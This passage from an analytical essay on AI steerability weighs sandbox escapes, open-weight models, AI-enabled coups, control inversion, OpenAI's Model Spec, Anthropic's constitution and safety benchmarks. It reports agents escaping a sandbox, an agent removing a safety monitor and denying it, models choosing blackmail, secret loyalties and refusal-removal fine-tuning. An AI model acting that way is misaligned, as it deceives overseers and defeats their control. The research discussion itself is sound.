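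The risk also grows with the number of agents. Suppose safeguards reduce the share of agents that would attack an outside company from one in ten to one in a thousand. Among 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one attacks is still about 70 percent, and a message board lets the others use whatever that one discovers. An improvement that is large enough for a hospital with one purchasing agent may be far too small for a company running thousands at once.

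Developers would have to repeat the test on successive models, with the same instructions and tasks, to find out whether steerability declines as capability increases. A rising rate of violations would suggest that it does, while a steady or falling rate would support Belrose and Pope.

Even if LeCun is right that the sandbox was the main problem, developers would also have to retest the sandbox with each new model, because the next generation of agents may escape one that held the last. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July, but the agents combined several flaws in it that nobody had known about.

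## Who does the steering

Suppose developers solve all these problems, and the hospital gets a purchasing agent that stays inside its sandbox and does exactly what the manager wants. Its safety then depends on what she wants. If she is corrupt and tells it to favor her cousin's firm, a human clerk might refuse or tell a colleague, but a perfectly obedient agent would place the orders and prepare convincing paperwork. The stakes are much higher with superintelligent AI. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power such AI gives people, including easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not it escapes control. If ten million people have an obedient expert assistant and one in a million of them wants to kill as many strangers as possible, ten people have expert help with mass murder.

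The hospital can protect itself from the manager by dividing authority. The finance director sets the spending limit, a committee approves suppliers, and any nurse can halt a delivery. The manager can then direct the agent, but she can't have it pay her cousin's firm unless the committee has approved that firm. A steerable AI therefore need not obey one person in everything, but somebody has to decide who holds which powers and be able to enforce the decision.

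### Models that anyone can download

Enforcing it is hardest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with suitable computers can then run and change the model. A hospital has good reasons to want such a model, because patient data can stay in the building and no company can withdraw or alter it.

Hoscilowicz describes the dilemma this creates. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it further, for instance on examples in which a request for help with a biological weapon gets a refusal. Someone who downloads the model can use the same algorithm to weaken those refusals, by training it on examples in which the request gets an answer. The attacker doesn't have to teach the model any biology, because refusal training left that knowledge in place. Authorized and unauthorized steerability therefore tend to increase together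 once attackers have the same access as the developers.

Some researchers have proposed removing dangerous knowledge from models, which they call unlearning. An obedient model can't explain how to make a weapon if it doesn't know how. But developers can only remove dangerous knowledge that they can identify and separate from useful knowledge. A hospital's model, for example, has to know which doses of a drug are lethal. Unlearning also wouldn't stop the corrupt manager, because buying gloves from a cousin takes the same skills as buying them from anyone else.

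Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with numbers that stay encrypted, could let people run a model without being able to read or change it. Hoscilowicz reports that this is still slower by orders of magnitude. At a thousandth of the normal speed, an answer that now takes ten seconds would take almost three hours. Developers can also try to publish weights in a fragile state, so that small changes ruin the model's general abilities. Hoscilowicz considers this a deterrent at most, and it would also stop an honest hospital from training the model on its own catalog.

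The only widely used solution is to keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. The provider can then watch for misuse and repair safeguards after release. Attackers can still try to get around the safeguards with clever prompts, but they can't retrain the model at will. But every customer depends on the provider, who can retrain the model at any time.

### LeCun's case for open platforms

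LeCun thinks this dependence is the greater danger. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and he doesn't want a handful of companies to decide what those assistants tell everyone. He compares the need for many different assistants to the need for a free and varied press. He therefore argues that the underlying platforms must be open so that people can adapt them to their own languages and values. He expects defenders with better AI to defeat criminals who download the same models, a claim he made in a narrower form in the 2019 debate.

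Recent attacks give him some support, though they don't show whether attackers or defenders will usually win. Hugging Face took days to stop OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and those agents weren't trying to cause damage. In November, an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions got through. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were still under way.

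Defenders need more than good AI. In software, they can use the same model as the attackers to look for flaws, and can start before the product is released. But they still have to repair what they find, and a hospital may be unable to replace an old infusion pump for months. The delays are worse against an engineered virus. An AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade others to take it.

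The number of attempts also matters, because a defense that stops 99.9 percent of attacks will still let some through if there are enough of them. That record would be excellent against credit card fraud but terrible against pandemics. LeCun's answer therefore works fairly well for harms that are limited and reparable, but badly where one successful attack is a catastrophe. Open release also makes it harder to keep the defenders' AI better than the attackers', because both get the same model. Defenders as a group probably have more computers than attackers, but a single hospital has fewer than a hostile state.

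His worry about concentrated control doesn't depend on any of this, and other researchers have taken it much further than he does.

### Taking power without needing people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Their argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

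Today even a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, go on strike or warn somebody, so power stays partly distributed even where the law doesn't distribute it. AI that can do their jobs removes this need. If it also obeys a single leader, that leader can act without persuading or frightening thousands of people.

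Suppose a coup needs the help of 1,000 officers, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent. If AI reduces the number of officers needed to ten, that chance rises to about 90 percent. Real officers influence one another's decisions, so the true figures would differ, but the example shows that AI could make a coup much easier without replacing everyone.

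Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could come about. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, for example by insisting that military robots put the leaders' commands first. Developers could give a model a secret loyalty that ordinary users never notice, and the model might pass that loyalty on to later models it helps build. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's. All three work better when people can steer AI more reliably.

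The argument is weaker for the period when robots are still replacing soldiers. The soldiers might object, and the robots need fuel and repairs. Officials could also require several people to approve any use of force. Davidson and his colleagues answer that military competition may push countries to adopt autonomous weapons before such safeguards are ready. That is plausible, but the danger then depends on choices governments haven't made yet.

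Open weights would help against exclusive access, since a plotter's opponents would have good AI too. But they would do little about an army whose robots obey one person, and a plotter who downloads a model can train away its refusal to help.

A plotter might also lose control of the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* at the forum LessWrong points out that anyone attempting such a coup has to trust AI to seize power and can't easily use people to keep that AI in check. The commenter adds that if the AI handed the country over as instructed, that would at least suggest that alignment was working.

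### Keeping authority over something much faster

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, thinks that nobody would stay in charge of a superintelligent AI. The newsletter Import AI quotes his 2025 paper *Control Inversion* as saying that increasingly autonomous AI will "more and more absorb power" instead of giving it to people as a tool does. If he is right, the winner of a race to build superintelligent AI would not get the power it was racing for.

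Aguirre considers control meaningful only if people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why they could not do this with a superintelligence. Control is adversarial, and people would face an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. Even a perfectly aligned system would think too fast and in too complex a way for people to direct it meaningfully. Competition also pushes companies and countries to hand over decisions and neglect safeguards.

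His second reason is the hardest for advocates of steerable AI to answer, because it applies even if they achieve everything they hope to. Suppose the purchasing agent works a thousand times as fast as the manager. While she sleeps for eight hours, it does 8,000 hours of work, about four years of a full-time job. In the morning she reads the agent's one-page summary. She has little idea whether to press her stop button, even though it works perfectly.

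Hoscilowicz's view that a more capable AI need not be harder to steer suggests a reply to the first reason. An AI becomes an adversary only if it wants something its operators don't, and being faster doesn't make it want something different. This is a fair objection to calling control inherently adversarial. But his tests on small models can't show whether a superintelligence would accept correction.

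The manager can answer the second reason too, because people often have authority over others who know more than they do. A patient can refuse an operation without understanding surgery. If the agent is corrigible, the manager can make it wait, however fast it thinks. Out of 10,000 decisions overnight, perhaps 20 can't be undone, and the agent could hold those for her to review in the morning. She would have to rely on an AI to pick them out and explain them honestly. She would therefore want a second AI, trained separately and with no reason to protect the first, just as a patient might ask a second surgeon.

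This suggests that Aguirre goes too far in calling control essentially unattainable. People can keep a real say in the most important decisions if the AI accepts correction and they are willing to wait. His third reason is harder to answer, because a hospital that waits until morning may lose the cheap gloves to one that doesn't, and an army that waits may lose a war.

### When the AI should refuse

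If obedience is dangerous, developers can limit it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe when their models should refuse.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns every instruction a level of authority. Root rules come only from the document, and nobody using the model can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules rank next, followed by instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then those from the user. Text that the model encounters while working has no authority of its own. In the hospital, the software firm that built the purchasing agent could forbid it to order opioids, and the manager could not lift the ban. If a supplier emailed the agent to ignore its instructions, the email should have no effect.

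OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

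Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new passage on judgment, which warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they didn't anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. So if the manager wants a three-year contract that looks unwise, the agent should point out the problem and then let her decide. A new section also requires the model to support correction and shutdown and to report signs that oversight has been compromised. Mowshowitz welcomes that section but regrets that users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects, which used to be a root rule. Side effects often fall on people other than the user, so users can now waive a protection meant partly for others.

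The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on virtue with OpenAI's rules of action and thinks the two companies have moved further apart. Claude, too, should give more weight to instructions from Anthropic than to those from business customers, and usually more to those from businesses than to those from users. But it may refuse any of them, including Anthropic, as a conscientious objector would. It must not lie, sabotage its work or try to escape to avoid correction, even when it is sure it is right.

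The constitution also forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. The reasoning is close to that of Davidson and his colleagues. Past seizures of power needed many people's help, so Claude should refuse, as some of those people would have.

OpenAI addresses the same danger with promises about what the company will permit, whereas the constitution tells the model itself what to refuse, whoever is asking. OpenAI's red-line principles, which Mowshowitz says are unchanged, state that humanity should control how AI is used, and that OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or for eroding participation in civic processes.

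Suppose a health minister orders the agent to hold back supplies from districts that voted for the opposition. A model that followed the Spec would look for a rule against this and probably find one, since the order is likely to be illegal. A model that followed the constitution would also check whether the minister was using power through a fair process and could be held to account. That could catch abuses that no rule describes, but it relies on the model's judgment of who is legitimate, which might be wrong after a disputed election. Because both documents tell the model to refuse without resisting correction, a mistaken refusal would delay the minister, but people could still stop the AI.

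That restraint also makes the refusal weaker than a soldier's, because whoever holds a model's weights can quickly train it to stop refusing. A clause that binds Anthropic lasts only as long as the people who train Claude keep it, and OpenAI can rewrite its root rules. The published documents therefore protect the public much better against a company's customers than against the company. A secret loyalty would not appear in them, so outsiders would need to examine the models to find one.

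They would also find that OpenAI admits to failures. It says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and Constantin notes that a week before the update, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Which humans stay in control

Governments have begun to name human control as a goal. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. His office lists four guardrails for an international agreement that Britain hopes to reach while it leads the G20 in 2027. Under these, AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The public should be confident that AI is a force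 for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

It isn't yet clear that anyone can meet the first of these. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

Even if the guardrails worked, the first would still leave "we" undefined. A general who took over a country with obedient robots could truthfully say that humans had kept control of the AI. Burnham answers that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. That excludes the general, but Davidson and his colleagues list heads of state among the most likely plotters, and some of them win elections first. The G20 also includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose national governments face no competitive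 elections.

The third guardrail would help if the experts could look for secret loyalties as well as accidents. But it covers developers, and none of the four explicitly provides for checks on how a government uses its own AI. An agreement could also bar police and military AI from taking orders from one person alone, and let courts and legislatures inspect its instructions. Governments might fear that these rules would slow them down in a war, and each would want proof that its rivals had accepted the same delay.

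## Whether work on steerability is safety research or capability research

Many governments, companies and charities set money aside for AI safety research, and they have to decide whether a project that makes AI easier to direct should get any of it. Capability research is work that mainly makes AI systems able to do more, and work on steerability can have that effect. A hospital will hand more work to a purchasing agent that follows instructions than to one that doesn't, so companies would want to sell steerable agents even if nobody worried about safety.

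### Why a steerable AI is also a more useful one

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano included this overlap in his statement of the problem. In Arbital's *The steering problem*, he supposes that programmers can use a system with human-level cognitive abilities but can't see inside it. He asks whether they could use it to write a program as useful as a well-motivated person with the same abilities.

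By his definition, a program is as useful as a person for some task if any project that relies on the person could use the program instead, without much more time, money or human labor and without many more side effects. If the hospital replaces a conscientious buyer with an agent, and the manager then has to double-check every order, her extra work makes the agent less useful. Making the agent more reliable at doing what she wants therefore makes it more useful in this sense.

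Steering an AI is a separate problem from making it more capable, although solving it makes capability more useful. Christiano gives the example of an AI that runs an academic conference. The organizers could try to specify everything that makes a conference good, but they would never finish. They could have the AI imitate successful organizers, but it would then do no better than they did. If they told it to maximize the participants' satisfaction, it would produce a conference that scored well on the satisfaction questionnaire. They would still have this difficulty even if they had a box that could run any algorithm instantly.

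Christiano acknowledges that programmers are already under pressure to make programs useful as well as smart. Recent work on steering serves both safety and usefulness. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent trained to watch another and correct it when it drifted from its goal. Task performance rose by 17.11 points with the most frequent interventions, a result that could be called either oversight or a product improvement. *RealControlBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering models, covers both safety and improvements in reasoning. Steering made aircraft both safer and worth building. Amo Alonso and Pavone end their article with Wilbur Wright's remark that once people had learned to balance and steer, "the age of flying machines will have arrived", and they expect the same of AI.

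### Judging research by its effects

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives three reasons why it doesn't work well to classify research by whether it mainly leads to safer or more powerful systems.

The effects of research are hard to foresee. Early physicists studied the motions of the stars and found laws that also govern objects on Earth. Similarly, a breakthrough in understanding neural networks could help people both control and improve them. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings, and this method also helped turn language models into popular products.

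Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Yudkowsky, who considers alignment extremely hard, thinks most existing research is useless or harmful. Christiano has defended work on human feedback and on agents built from language models. Most machine learning research has little effect on general AI in either direction. Making a program slightly better at reading X-rays is what Ngo calls applications research, and he thinks it makes little sense to count its developers on either side.

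These are good reasons not to expect anyone to classify a paper just by reading it. But effects still matter, because a funder who wants safer AI ultimately cares about them. The other tests are indirect ways to estimate them.

### Judging research by its aim

A commenter on Ngo's proposal preferred to define alignment research as research that aims primarily to make AI aligned, and capability research as research that aims primarily to make it more capable. The commenter wanted more people to spend their days asking whether an AI built by their colleagues would be aligned, and how to make that more likely. People usually state their motives, so motives are easier to judge than effects many years away.

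Ngo objected that, under this definition, a team that trained a frontier model to study its safety would count as doing alignment research. He added that someone could read all of Chris Olah's papers on what happens inside neural networks and still not know whether the definition made Olah an alignment researcher. He also argued that funders who used the definition would reward applicants for saying the right things.

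The commenter replied that the definition was advice to researchers about what to work on, and that funders should judge whether a proposed project looks useful. That division is sensible, but it means funders must still judge projects by their effects. Researchers' aims may help them do this. Another participant argued that researchers who care about AI going well choose more useful projects, even within the same field. Ngo thought the best discoveries tend to come from people who find the subject fascinating.

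### Worst cases and what goes on inside

Ngo classifies research by how much it addresses a model's worst behavior, rather than its average performance, and by how much it helps explain the model's thinking, rather than dealing only with its behavior. The worst behavior may be rare and may occur only when the model expects nobody to notice. He reserves "alignment research" for work that scores high on both criteria, and "capability research" for engineering that improves average performance. A lot of work lies somewhere in between.

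He compares the focus on worst cases to computer security. Ideally, every programmer would write secure software, but this rarely happens unless security is some team's main job. His analogy for the other criterion comes from psychology. Mid-twentieth-century behaviorists studied only what people and animals did, and critics objected that this could not explain how people cope with endless new sentences. Similarly, a purchasing agent whose goal is good marks may behave just like one whose goal is to keep the wards supplied, so researchers would have to look inside the agents to tell them apart.

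Both criteria can mislead. Work on a parking robot's worst-case behavior may make parking safe without addressing AI that deceives people. Understanding how networks work may help people build more capable ones. Ngo expects this of most research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network during training. Another researcher broadly agreed with him but thought he put too much weight on understanding today's neural networks, because it might be better to find a different route to AI that people understand from the start. LeCun could defend a new architecture with much the same argument.

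### Measuring whether safety scores track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, distrust verbal arguments about which research is which and propose a statistical test instead. Their title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. If a safety score goes up whenever models become more capable, a company can raise it by training a bigger model. They tested this in three steps:

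1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the tests on the same scale.
2. They calculated the weighted combination of those scores that best captures how the models differ, which accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation. This gave each model one capability score. A small Qwen model got −7.56, for example, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B got 4.85.
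3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and calculated how well the rankings agreed.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. For *n* models without ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose the hospital compares five purchasing agents. From most to least capable, they rank 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th at following instructions. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. At stopping on command they rank 3rd, 5th, 1st, 4th and 2nd. The squared differences add up to 26, so ρ is −0.3. In this example, more capable agents seem to be better at following instructions but not at stopping on command.

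Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40 percent as low. For comparison, they found an average correlation of 67.5 percent among the capability tests themselves.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a model standing in for people rates highly | 78.7% |
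| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. These include MT-Bench, which matters most for steerability because they use it to measure how well AI follows its operators' goals. Some researchers hold that "aimability", how easily people can direct an AI toward a goal, is different from capability. Ren and colleagues answer that many such distinctions make no difference on these benchmarks. Their finding is strong evidence against advertising a high MT-Bench score as a safety achievement. It is much weaker evidence about steerability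 in general, because a good score for conversation doesn't show whether an agent would accept a changed goal or an order to stop.

Tests designed for controllability might also track capability. According to The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task*, larger models were more controllable, although control problems remained. Hoscilowicz, by contrast, found little difference between the two sizes of Qwen3 he compared.

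Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation with general capabilities doesn't make a safety benchmark good. A test of whether an agent prefers blue gloves to white ones might easily have a low correlation too. They recommend that safety researchers avoid problems that correlate highly with capabilities, because more capable models will probably solve them anyway. This is reasonable as long as the correlation holds. But if training rewards successful lies, honesty might improve for several generations and then get worse once models lie well enough to be believed.

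A negative correlation can also be hard to interpret. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. GPT-2's inability to help doesn't show that it would refuse if it could.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by testing a safety method on one unchanged model. Ren and colleagues doubt that this practice would last as a norm. They note that research on robustness to corrupted images once used measures that adjusted for capability, but later work moved away from them. They also say that Google DeepMind and others have reported a question-answering score as a safety result, although the benchmark's creators had included that score only for comparison.

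### What later studies found

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when the researchers averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only how often the model recognized safe records. Whether R-Judge passes Ren and colleagues' test can therefore depend on the scoring method.

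The result also depends on the choice of models. That correlation of 0.16 was 0.85 when only the first nine models were included. With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Their correlation was −0.64 with those seven models but 0.02 with 18. A quarter of random groups of seven gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so such a figure is weak evidence for a funder if it comes from only a handful of models.

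R-Judge's official score also rewards always answering "unsafe". If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that does this scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. On AgentHarm, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest of the 18 models, scored as the safest. AgentHarm's score counts completed harm rather than refusals, so a model may do well partly because it is too weak to complete the harmful task.

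More capable agents were not reliably safer. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge did better at ordinary retail tasks (correlation 0.60) but were also more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (correlation with avoiding these, −0.44). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks, several of which provide preliminary evidence that more capable models misbehave more or are easier to attack. However, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that training aimed at safety made agents less vulnerable than general progress alone would predict. These findings suggest that developers can't just wait for better models to make agents safe, and that targeted work can help.

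### Three pieces of work, judged by every test

LeCun's architecture, the JEPA-Shield safety check and ControlBench have all been presented as work on safe or controllable AI, but the tests give very different results for them.

| Test | LeCun's architecture | JEPA-Shield | ControlBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | Mainly capability | Both, for a narrow task | Safety, if developers use it |
| Stated aim | Capability in 2022, both by 2024 | Safety | Safety |
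| Worst-case focus | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Understanding cognition | A little | A little | No |
| Correlation with capability | No safety score | Not measured | Only one model tested |

If we classify research by its aim, LeCun's 2022 paper is capability research, because it is mainly about more efficient learning. But he later described much the same design as safe, which by the same test would make the work partly safety research.

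If the architecture works, its clearest effect will be machines that can do more in the physical world. It would also put the machine's objectives in a separate module, but this makes the machine safer only if someone knows which objectives to put there. People who disagree about that will disagree about the architecture's effect on safety, as Ngo predicted. Separate modules would make it easier for researchers to know where to look inside the machine, which counts slightly in the design's favor on Ngo's second criterion. The test of Ren and colleagues requires a safety score, which the architecture lacks. A score based on the number of broken guardrails would probably correlate closely with capability, because the guardrails can check only what the world model predicts.

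JEPA-Shield improves both safety and performance. In the tractor-trailer test, adding the check eliminated the unsafe runs and produced 21 more successes in 96 attempts. Kim and colleagues work at two universities and at Toyota, which has a commercial interest in vehicles that park well, but they aim to keep a robot within physical limits. The check considers the worst positions the trailer might plausibly be in. It also converts the model's internal predictions into trailer positions, but these reveal nothing about motives.

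One can run a rough version of the correlation test on their tractor-trailer results, using parking success as the measure of general capability. Among the full system, the version without the check and the planner with a collision penalty, more success always goes with fewer unsafe runs, so ρ is 1. Adding a large Nvidia robot model lowers ρ to 0.4. That model parked successfully in only 3.1 percent of its runs but was unsafe in just 26 percent, because it usually failed harmlessly. Neither correlation means much with so few systems, and Wang and colleagues found the same problem with seven models.

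ControlBench's stated aim makes it the clearest case of safety research. It deliberately looks for failures by disguising harmful requests as ordinary work. It doesn't try to explain them, since the model that judges each run is told to go by what the agent did. Li and colleagues tested only GPT-5.2 with different safeguards, so their results can't show whether the score tracks capability. Testing twenty models would help, but a weak agent might look controllable because it couldn't complete the task. The paper's definition of controllability requires an agent to stay useful when unrestricted, but ControlBench doesn't measure that.

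The effect of steerability work depends on whether developers act on the results. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with creators of safety benchmarks, who often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks as intended, or at all. Some doubted that published safety benchmarks mean much.

ControlBench is closer to safety research than LeCun's architecture on effects, stated aim and worst-case focus, but the architecture does slightly better on understanding cognition. JEPA-Shield counts as safety research on some tests and capability research on others, and a single label would hide that it does two things well. For such work, a funder could ask who would pay for it otherwise. Companies have good reason to prevent failures their customers will notice, such as a carmaker's dented trailers or a software firm's late deliveries of gloves. Customers have much more trouble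 noticing a convincing false report, or an agent that would resist a shutdown nobody has yet ordered. Work on those failures has a stronger claim to safety funding, even if it also improves the product.

### What to build first

Byrnes and LeCun also disagree about what researchers should work on first. In his 2023 critique, Byrnes imagines a plan to bioengineer a new intelligent species, with only a few vague phrases on how to make it care about people or stay under their control. He would not accept the answer that there were still details to work out. He would want all other work on the plan to stop until someone had solved that problem, and he thinks the same about LeCun's architecture and its cost module.

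Byrnes anticipates the reply that a vision paper like LeCun's naturally treats every part briefly, and he answers that some parts are more dangerous than others to leave until last. A machine without a good planner can't do much, while one with a good planner and a bad cost function might pursue its own ends without caring about people. Nobody knows that a good cost function is possible. Kind people exist, but Byrnes points out that kindness might depend on growing up in a human body, among other people and at human speed. Even if a solution exists, finding it could take so long that researchers publish the rest of the design first. He also complains that LeCun's public statements make LeCun seem opposed to work on the problem.

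LeCun has compared worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today to worrying about the safety of turbojet engines in 1920. Until someone has a halfway credible design, he says, people are "discussing the sex of angels". He expects AI to become safe as cars and airliners did, through repeated refinement. He doesn't claim this will be easy, and he accepts that small mistakes may hurt some people, but he thinks they won't wipe out humanity.

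JEPA-Shield partly supports LeCun. Kim and colleagues had to measure the errors of a working world model before they could choose a safety margin, which they couldn't have done with a sketch from 2022. But Byrnes could ask what the machine's cost function would reward before anyone had built it. The comparison with 1920 has also become weaker since LeCun raised more than a billion dollars to build such machines. He can answer that researchers are still years from knowing whether they are on the right path. Still, investors found the design credible enough to finance, so people can reasonably ask now what will go into the cost module.

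The comparison also assumes that people can survive and correct early failures. When an airliner crashes, investigators can recover the wreckage, airlines can ground similar aircraft, and engineers can fix the fault. Byrnes expects AI to stop resembling aircraft in this respect once an agent can foresee being corrected, because it may then conceal its faults or copy itself to somewhere people can't reach.

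Suppose the first generation of such machines has a 20 percent chance of a serious failure, and each later generation has half the risk of the one before, so engineers are learning steadily, as LeCun expects. This may be good enough if they can correct every failure. But if failures become irreversible from the third generation onward, and happen independently, the chance of at least one irreversible failure is about 10 percent. If they become irreversible only from the sixth, it is about 1 percent. The engineers learn equally fast in both cases, but the risk is lower in the second because they have three more generations to learn before failures become irreversible.

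Nobody knows how long that is. People can easily correct a parking robot, so LeCun's method suits the machines that researchers can build with his ideas today. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 is less reassuring. The company stopped its agents and learned from the incident, but one of its teams had seen early signs in May and didn't prevent what followed. Byrnes's proposal also has a weakness, because it assumes that researchers can work out a good cost function before they have the machine it is meant for. He has tried for years without finding one. If LeCun's company paused and its competitors didn't, the pause might also achieve little.

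Christiano recommends working on steerability and capability in parallel. He argues that a small field can't catch up by hiring many people at the last moment, and that progress in AI may come as a surprise. He thought at the time that AI would probably not match human abilities within a few decades. That forecast now looks too slow, which strengthens his case for starting early.

The researcher who wanted less emphasis on today's neural networks suggests another rule, which is to leave the parts that make a machine dangerous until last. LeCun's modular design would allow this. Researchers could improve the world model and test guardrails on narrow tasks, then wait to connect them to a planner with open-ended goals until they had a cost function that passed demanding tests. This would work only if everyone with a good enough world model showed the same restraint, and AMI Labs plans to share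 its research openly, which could help more people build one.
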